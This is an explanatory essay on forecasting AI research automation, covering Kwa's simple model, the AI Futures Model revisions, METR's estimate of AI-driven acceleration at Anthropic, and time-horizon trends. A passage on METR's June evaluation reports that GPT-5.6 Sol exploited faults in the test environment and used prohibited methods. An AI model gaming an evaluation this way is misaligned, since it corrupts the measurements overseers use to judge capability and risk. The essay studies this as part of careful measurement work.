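Thomas Kwa found this model hard to understand and too dependent on a few uncertain choices. In February 2026 Kwa published a much smaller one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It has two equations:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E))

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the efficiency of the algorithms, and S′ is the speed at which it rises.
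- L is the amount of human research labour, and C is computing power, so C × S is effective compute.
- f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do.
- α and ζ determine how much research output rises with more labour and with more computing power.
- β determines how quickly further improvements become harder to find.
- E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks.
- v determines how quickly gains in capability turn into more automation.
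- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

The first two terms of the first equation, (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ, give the research output. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so each remaining task gets twice as many people when AI can do half the tasks, and a hundred times as many when it can do 99%. The speed of the AI does not appear in the equation because Kwa assumes that people are always the slower part. The exponent α reflects that a hundred times as many people produce less than a hundred times as much research, because they get in each other's way and compete for the same chips.

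| Tasks AI can do | People per remaining task | Research output if α = 0.25 | Research output if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

Kwa's ranges give an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.25, AI that does half of all research tasks raises output by only a fifth, and AI that does nearly all of them roughly triples it.

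Diminishing returns counteract this. Dividing the first equation by S shows that the growth rate of S is research output multiplied by S^(−β). Kwa assumes that S was growing fivefold a year in January 2026. If β is 0.5, a fivefold rise in S cuts the growth rate to 45% of what it was, unless research output rises 2.2-fold. Kwa also assumes that until 2029 human labour doubles each year and computing power grows 2.6-fold. With α at 0.25 and ζ at 0.65, those two increases raise research output about 2.2-fold a year. That is enough to maintain the growth rate of S, so any automation raises it. After 2029, Kwa assumes that growth in human labour slows to 10% a year and that growth in computing power drops to about twofold and keeps falling. From then on, much of the automation only offsets this slowdown.

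The second equation gives the date. For AI to go from doing 50% of tasks to 73%, effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/v), which Kwa puts between about 4.5 and 67. In the middle of Kwa's ranges, AI can do 37.5% of tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, so reaching 99% takes a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the starting pace of 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5), that would take 5.7 years, until the autumn of 2031. The median date in Kwa's simulations is in the second half of 2032 or slightly earlier.

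So a calculation with constant growth and no feedback comes within about a year of the full model. In Kwa's simulations, algorithmic efficiency grows very fast, but slightly slower than exponentially. The feedback sustains the trend as its other causes weaken, but does not sharply accelerate it. In most simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. With the same central values as above, growth in computing power accounts for a factor of about 90, hiring for about 2, and automation up to 99% for about 3.

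To be cautious, Kwa assumes that AI never automates every task, that doing more of one task cannot make up for slow work on another, and that research taste has no special role. Kwa concludes that AI will become extremely powerful by the mid-2030s even if the more dramatic parts of the AI Futures Model are wrong, and that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. The last claim is too strong, because models that draw their inputs from the same circle of people will tend to agree. Kwa took the parameter values from other AI timelines models and from asking around, and calls them educated guesses.

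### Structure and hidden guesses

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. One of them determines whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier or harder as effective compute grows. According to the METR note, changing it can move the date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. A sceptic can fairly say that the modeller picks the date by choosing this parameter's value. Similarly, with Kokotajlo's settings, replacing the accelerating time-horizon curve with a plain exponential, and changing nothing else, moved the date from 2029 to 2034.

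Cutting the number of parameters to eight makes the guesses easier to see but does not remove them. Kwa's model replaces that parameter with v, along with an estimate of how much research AI could already do in early 2026, and nobody has measured either well. The smaller model seems less sensitive. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the date only to 2034, and slow automation pushes it past 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6. But Kwa drew each parameter independently from a range Kwa chose, so this stability partly reflects the width of the ranges. The smaller model also does not cover takeoff after full automation, which required many of the AI Futures Project's extra parameters.

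Testing against past data would normally settle which model is better. Kwa thinks such a test is probably impossible here, because the model mainly represents AI's effect on AI research, and AI did very little of that research before 2025. Past data therefore cannot check the feedback that distinguishes these models from a fitted curve.

A model's structure is still useful because it rules out some combinations of beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that experiments depend mostly on computing power cannot also expect a tenfold gain in coding speed to produce tenfold progress. The structure also shows which quantities would be worth measuring. But neither use makes a forecast date reliable, and reasoning about causes can even get the direction of change wrong. In December 2025 Kokotajlo noted that the time-horizon trend had steepened in 2024. He attributed this to a rapid expansion of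 reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that he thought companies could not sustain, and he considered a slowdown more likely than not within a year or two. By April 2026 new models had stayed on the steep trend.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project had used an earlier model for the dates in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research by the end of 2027. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model.

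Much of titotal's critique concerned a version of the time-horizon curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the doublings together take T ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10T. With a first doubling of four and a half months, the time horizon becomes infinite within 45 months, whether it is an hour today or a second. titotal objected that the forecast therefore barely depended on what AI could currently do, and that it included too little evidence for such a curve. titotal also found that the model's curve matched past time horizons poorly, and that a graph the forecasters had circulated did not show the curve their code produced. titotal ended by warning against basing important life decisions on such a model.

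The forecasters accepted the complaint about the graph and some of the technical complaints. They defended the accelerating curve with their argument that time horizons must eventually become infinite. On the last point, they replied that people have to plan around some view of the future, and that an explicit model with weak evidence can still be better than an unexamined guess. That reply is reasonable. Their argument about the curve is weaker, because it shows that the curve must steepen at some point but gives no reason to think that it is steepening now, or by 10% per doubling.

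The larger concessions came with the new model in December 2025. The comparison in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* uses the *superhuman coder*, a milestone somewhat stronger than the Automated Coder. With median settings and an accelerating curve, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one gave December 2031. The group divided the five years roughly as follows:

- two years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation of coding;
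- one year came from including the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had left out;
- one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff;
- one year came from other parameter changes, mostly to the time-horizon trend.

The first item included two plain mistakes. One was an unnoticed assumption in the old model that doubling research speed would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever, which amounts to setting β to zero in Kwa's equation. The other was a bug in how the code filled in AI's effect on research between the present and the superhuman coder. This bug accounted for half of the difference in that effect. By contrast, only 0.6 of the five years came from the measured trend in 80% time horizons turning out slower than expected.

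titotal was therefore right to doubt the model's dates, although some of the most costly errors lay in the treatment of research and not in the shape of the time-horizon curve. Lifland's own judgment had also done better than the model by the group's later standard. Lifland had put the median for the superhuman coder at 2030 when the model gave December 2028, simply to allow for errors nobody had found yet. Within a year, however, the corrected model looked too slow.

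### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR tried to measure the feedback directly in the autumn of 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

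The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

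METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80% of it, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

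Readers cannot check the most important step, which is attributing the faster progress to AI. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to list what it had seen, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is thus an expert judgment by people with unusually good access.

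The number matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains thresholds for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling would imply

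In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) used METR's estimate to infer how much AI must be helping researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability depends on training computation as well as algorithms, and growth in training computation did not speed up, so algorithmic progress must have more than doubled its pace. With Kwa's growth rates, it would need to be about 2.6 times as fast. Cotra allowed for a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole speed-up.

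Better algorithms in turn come from both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, α is 0.5, and the labour uplift must be the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires an uplift of 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace requires a still larger uplift. Cotra arrived at an uplift of about 10 times, with wide uncertainty, and noted that Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

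The answer is very sensitive to the exponent. With α at 0.25, near the middle of Kwa's range, speeding up algorithmic progress two to three times would require a labour uplift of 16 to 81 times. In Kwa's model, that means AI doing between 94% and 99% of research tasks. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the central parts of training, or with Kwa's estimate that the share was 25% to 50% at the start of the year. Labour may matter more than Kwa assumed, AI may help researchers in ways that a division into automated and human tasks leaves out, or METR may have given AI too much of the credit.

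In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist argued for something like the last possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. In this account, progress at the frontier had already doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. If AI assistance had caused a second such speed-up across the industry, the frontier should have been moving at four times its original pace by November 2026, and it wasn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise dates a clear acceleration on several measures to the arrival of reasoning models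 in 2024, but cautions that it may not extend to tasks where correct answers are hard to verify.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a partial answer. It argues that scores from unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace, which the public models alone would allow. Adding the latest of these scores raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. But nostalgebraist proposed that a one-time cause had produced a lasting change in pace, and internal scores that keep rising quickly fit that explanation too. METR's reasons for preferring AI as the cause are in the part that Anthropic removed. They may be good reasons, and METR had already allowed for other causes in late 2025. The public evidence for the acceleration is much stronger than for its cause.

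Davidson's reading falls between the two. If AI did not cause the speed-up, either some other input grew faster or the same research effort now produces more progress, and the latter would itself strengthen the third link of the loop. METR's evidence tests the second link least. A doubling without faster growth in training computation counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps, but not against the more moderate view, which Davidson finds more plausible, that a shortage of computing power will stop the acceleration at several times today's pace.

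### Three revisions in 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times as this evidence came in. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates earlier because AI coding had improved faster than they expected.

In August the group began giving the most weight to coding uplift instead of time horizons. Lifland and colleagues explained that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In a simple version of their calculation, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. That takes about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

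The formula's weak point is its estimate of present uplift. Estimates from Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while a METR study had found only 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In the same formula, a present uplift of 4 gives September 2027 and one of 1.2 gives May 2029. These dates are less than two years apart, compared with the 21 years between 2028 and 2049. Changing the anchor was therefore an improvement, though the simple version still extrapolates a curve and includes no feedback.

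| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April revision | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Lifland and colleagues also give wide 80% intervals, from January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and from June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029.

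METR's assessment appeared less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Even the fastest version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November 2026. The assessment was the biggest reason they now forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029.

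They reached the new dates in several ways. In one, they kept the existing model but discarded every simulation that did not match the 1.7-fold acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027. The median moved later when they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026. Discarding simulations makes sense if the model is sound and actual progress happens to be near the fast end of its range. If the equations are wrong, the few remaining simulations may match METR's number by accident, and their later course is weak evidence of what will happen. The group investigated why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

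The group's simpler methods gave similar dates without the feedback loop. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste at the recent pace gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027, and extending staff estimates of labour uplift gave mid-2028. The group relied partly on these extrapolations after its mechanistic model had failed to anticipate the acceleration. The case for 2027 rests more on the recent pace of progress than on the feedback loop.

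It also depends heavily on one estimate. If the true acceleration were 1.3, the low end of what METR thought unsurprising, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.24. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year, so a result of 1.24 would have been little surprise and given much less reason to move the dates. Davidson also moved towards earlier dates but was less confident than the AI Futures Project that an intelligence explosion would follow.

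### Data that would test the feedback

If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old rate through 2027, that alone won't show whether there is a loop in which AI speeds up AI research. It would fit nostalgebraist's explanation, because a one-time change in training methods could raise the pace and leave it there. It would also fit Cotra's, in which AI has to help more and more just to keep up the faster pace as ideas get harder to find. A further clear rise in the pace, without faster growth in computing power or another new training method, would be much stronger evidence for the loop. If the pace instead returned to the old rate while AI assistance kept growing, that would be strong evidence against it.

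To tell the explanations in the middle apart, researchers need to measure labour uplift and the pace of progress together. If randomised trials showed a small uplift while progress stayed fast, something else would have to be causing the speed-up. If uplift rose from 4 to 20 and the pace hardly changed, AI would be supplying labour that companies could not use, probably because they lacked computing power for experiments. Staff surveys alone are not enough to measure uplift, since an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kwa suggests repeating uplift trials over several years, grading records of real coding sessions for difficulty and success, and giving older models the work that people now give to newer ones. The last of these would help estimate v, one of the two parameters that most affect Kwa's date.

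Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI would help too, since OpenAI also has strong coding agents and already had its gain from reasoning models in 2024. If AI assistance sped up Anthropic, OpenAI's progress should speed up again. If it doesn't, nostalgebraist's account becomes more likely, unless OpenAI has less computing power to spare for experiments or uses its agents less well. An outside group with access to both companies could check this, and publishing the evidence that Anthropic removed would let others judge METR's 80% figure.

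Meanwhile, AI progress is becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would practically stop measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks are so expensive to build and to time with human workers. It might then be impossible to tell from time horizons whether progress was still exponential or had become faster than exponential.

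## Extrapolating measured trends in AI capability

A forecaster can extend a trend without knowing how much AI speeds up researchers or how much extra chips raise their output. A straight line has only two parameters, a level and a slope, and both come from data, whereas the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and data support only some of them. Trend forecasts can also be corrected quickly, because each new AI model adds a data point, and within a few months these points show whether progress is still on the line.

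On an exponential trend, even large measurement errors may have a limited effect on forecasts. If every measured time horizon were ten times too long, the slope would stay the same and a milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later than forecast, or just under two years at seven months per doubling. Forecasters can also test a trend against past data, which they cannot do with models of automated research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to models from 2023 to 2025 alone, extended it backwards, and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019.

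### Simple methods in forecasting contests

The best general evidence for simple extrapolation comes from the Makridakis competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1982. The organisers hide the latest values in real data series, such as sales, prices and industrial output, then compare how accurately entrants forecast them. The 1982 contest used 1,001 series and the third, published in 2000, used 3,003. In both, complex statistical methods did not reliably beat simple ones such as exponential smoothing, a running average that gives recent values the most weight. Averaging the forecasts of several methods usually worked better still.

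Simple methods had less of an advantage in later contests. The fourth contest, in 2018, had 100,000 series. Its winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network, although entries that used only machine learning did badly. Machine learning won the fifth contest, which used Walmart sales data and let entrants train on thousands of related series. A chart of leading AI models has a few dozen points at most, so the contests before these two are the closer comparison.

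Even those contests give only modest support to long extrapolations of AI progress. Entrants forecast no more than six years ahead from yearly data and 18 months ahead from monthly data, mostly in series whose near future resembled their past. Methods that let a trend gradually flatten also tended to beat methods that extended it at full strength. However, anyone who had flattened AI trends this way at the start of 2026 would have forecast slower progress and been less accurate than someone who extended them at full strength.

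### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks that a program can score. The original 2025 suite had 170 tasks: 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 longer tasks of up to 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One of the easiest tasks is to pick out the shell script from a list of four file names, and one of the hardest is to achieve a 30-fold speedup of a program that tests trading strategies.

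Skilled people then do the tasks while being timed. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts or, where METR has no usable times, an expert's estimate. The people were experienced but had no prior familiarity with the specific problems. On a few of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Work that takes a newcomer two hours may therefore take an insider between 7 and 24 minutes.

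Next, each AI attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve of success against task length:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the AI's 50% time horizon, and β determines how sharply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the term in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%. Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, a typical ratio in the original data. The curve then gives it a 35% chance of completing a ten-hour task and a 23% chance of completing a 20-hour task.

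The logistic curve is used for convenience and does not explain why AI fails at longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles and compares the logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. The two curves give similar horizons and rank the AI models in nearly the same order. A model's odds of success can also vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

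In the last step, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. METR uses the release dates only in this step, so the earlier steps don't force the points into a line. In the original paper, horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. On the fitted line, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

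METR's estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises the estimates for all models together. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) confirmed this by redoing the analysis, treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. One possible flaw could not be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to more able people, the long tasks would appear shorter than they should, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

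### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons depend on one family of tasks, mostly in software, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks. Epoch AI also fits logistic curves, but it infers each benchmark's difficulty from AI models' scores rather than from how long tasks take humans. Because it estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, it can compare models that never took the same tests. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. Fithian and a co-author point out that these scores are harder to interpret than time horizons, which are measured in human working time.

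Each extra point on the index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so exponential growth in the time horizon should correspond roughly to a straight line on the index. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November, it reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which put the model above the trend. The score was five points above the previous high, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier rate.

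An overall score can hide differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A forecaster interested in automated research may care more about the software score, but the overall index is harder for a company to raise by training on one kind of task.

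### Which years to fit

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours in November 2025. AI's time horizon would reach 167 hours, or one month of work, in the autumn of 2028 if it doubled every seven months from there, or in the summer of 2027 if it doubled every four. The data support either rate, depending on which models the forecaster includes.

METR released a second version of its measurements, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks, raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 AI models. The table extends each of METR's fitted trends from a time horizon of five hours in November 2025.

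| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Month-long tasks by | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Month-long tasks by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | August 2028 | 196 days | August 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | March 2028 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | May 2027 | 89 days | February 2027 |

On the newer suite, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 makes the projected date 18 months earlier, while changing the suite moves it by six months at most. The new tasks still made the recent trend steeper, because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

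Trends fitted to short periods are also unstable. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their own 2024–2025 trend because it was based on only seven models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Five months later, METR estimated 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

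Statistics alone cannot settle which period to use. The long period is the better guide if 2024 and 2025 were a temporary burst, and the short one is better if the cause of progress changed permanently. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues for a burst on the same grounds as Kokotajlo, that companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 and a full return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Trend extrapolation is supposed to avoid causal arguments like this one, but a forecaster who fits only the recent years also makes a causal assumption, usually without stating it.

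Fithian finds that the step from 3 minutes to 30 is relatively easy, which is another reason to be careful with recent slopes. In METR's revised figures, a leading model had a horizon of about four minutes in late 2023, and another had a horizon of an hour in early 2025. Some of the steepening after 2023 may therefore reflect how easy that step is. This cannot explain the fast growth since early 2025, when horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

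The choice of success rate also matters. In the original data, the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace. But Claude Opus 4.5, despite its record 50% horizon, had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes. Noise in the estimates for long tasks may explain some of this discrepancy. Even an 80% success rate is too low for work in which failures are serious or hard to notice. But measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 varied tasks of each length and almost error-free scoring.

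### Cotra's forecast for 2026 and the saturated tests

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. On 20 February METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March the estimate stood at about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings Cotra had expected in 2026 had already happened. On 5 March she wrote that her forecast looked much too conservative, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

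Cotra treated the 12-hour estimate as rough because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave more weight to Opus 4.6's results on the 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from precise specifications, projects that would each take one person weeks or months.

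The interval was so wide because the benchmark was close to saturation. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs shorter tasks that the AI mostly solves and longer ones that it mostly fails. When the AI solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain for estimating where its success rate falls, so the data only weakly rule out a very long horizon. One or two more successes then change the estimate substantially, as *How to game the METR plot* pointed out about an earlier stage, when the relevant range contained only 14 tasks. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and had estimated the rest.

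Saturation also makes the estimates more sensitive to small decisions in the analysis. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical technique that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

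Cheating became a further problem in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the test environment, or used methods the tasks prohibited, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated these attempts, so a forecast that extrapolates from such a model's result partly reflects METR's scoring rules.

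### METR's measurements in November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update on 20 November, with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the update's main figures from the news site The Information. GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task that leading models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A month of work is about four times as long as a week, or two doublings, so at that pace AI would be able to complete month-long tasks around the middle of 2027.

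The new figure also allows a rough check of the fitting periods. Extending the three version 1.1 trends from five hours in November 2025 to November 2026 gives:

- about 18 hours with the trend since 2019;
- about 34 hours with the trend since 2023;
- about 83 hours with the trend since 2024.

A 40-hour work week is closest to the middle of the three figures. GPT-6 Astra came out some time before the update, so the true pace was probably a little faster than this comparison implies. Measured in doublings, the long-run trend was the least accurate of the three. Cotra's January forecast was too low, though 40 hours is exactly her 80th percentile. Her March guess of over 100 hours now looks too high, unless models newer than GPT-6 Astra do far better. One year of results, with a change of task suite, is not enough to tell which fitting period will work best next.

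The update's results are weaker on work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, AI models designed evaluations, but METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so there is much less feedback to train on.

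### Exponentials that turn into S-curves

Nothing grows exponentially for ever, and an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential in its early stages. The algebra shows how long the resemblance can last. If y is a logistic curve with ceiling L, and E is the exponential that it follows at first, then

y ÷ E = 1 − y ÷ L

A logistic curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is 10% below the exponential it followed at first. The two percentages stay equal as the curve rises, so at half the ceiling it is 50% below. In version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon estimates, the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half the central estimate to 2.3 times it. With that much uncertainty, a single measurement could hardly reveal a slowdown until the curve was one doubling from its ceiling.

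METR replies that the data have shown no slowdown, and that a logistic curve fitted only to its early part can have its ceiling almost anywhere. The objection is therefore correct but doesn't help predict when growth will slow. It applied equally in 2020, when the horizon was only seconds. Forecasting a slowdown requires identifying a specific limit and when it will take effect, as in the argument about reinforcement learning. That argument was reasonable, but the pace reported in November was still close to the fast one. Separate S-curves can also add up to a long exponential if a new technique takes over as an old one stops producing gains, though nobody can be sure that the next technique will arrive in time.

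### Benchmark progress and useful work

A measure can keep rising after it has stopped tracking what people care about. AI companies put much of their effort into coding, machine learning and cybersecurity, the skills that METR's original suite tests. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the trend is unlikely to generalise because companies have commercial reasons to train these skills. It does not accuse them of deliberately targeting the chart.

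METR has checked whether its trend holds on other kinds of tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks for messiness, based on features such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR also found exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skill, horizons in early 2026 were almost four times as long as METR's, yet doubled about every five months. These results suggest that growth rates are more consistent across tasks than the horizons themselves. But most of the tests use automatic scoring, and METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

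Naam compares horizons on benchmarks with records of work inside AI companies, and the two could differ in level or in slope. If horizons on real work were always a 33rd of those on benchmarks, they would lag by about five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month doubling time, and forecasters could still use the trend by adding that delay. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Four months of data from one company are not enough to establish a slope, but if the difference lasts, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecast.

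### Long tasks made of short ones

Cotra gives a reason the trend might underestimate how fast AI time horizons will grow. Several people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but a team can plan a month-long software project and build its parts separately. Cotra suggests that many such projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks at most. If so, an AI that reliably does 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some copies planning the work and others carrying it out. The time horizon would then rise faster than exponentially without a comparable jump in ability.

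METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a thousand-hour task. Large projects fall between that and a single indivisible job, and Cotra doubts that they divide cleanly. Splitting a six-month project into pieces that people could finish without understanding the whole might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team needs, which would remove the part of a task's length that comes only from its volume. For tasks up to about 20 hours, a team and one person have needed very similar amounts of time. These times may diverge for month-long tasks, so the 167-hour milestone is less clearly defined than the 5-hour one.

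### Tasks AI cannot yet do

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does at some minimal level, but objects to using it for tasks at which AI still fails almost completely. Scores near zero have no useful slope, and a straight line through them might put success decades or centuries away. METR's test of evaluation design is now in that position, because it has produced no useful results to date from which a forecaster could extend a trend.

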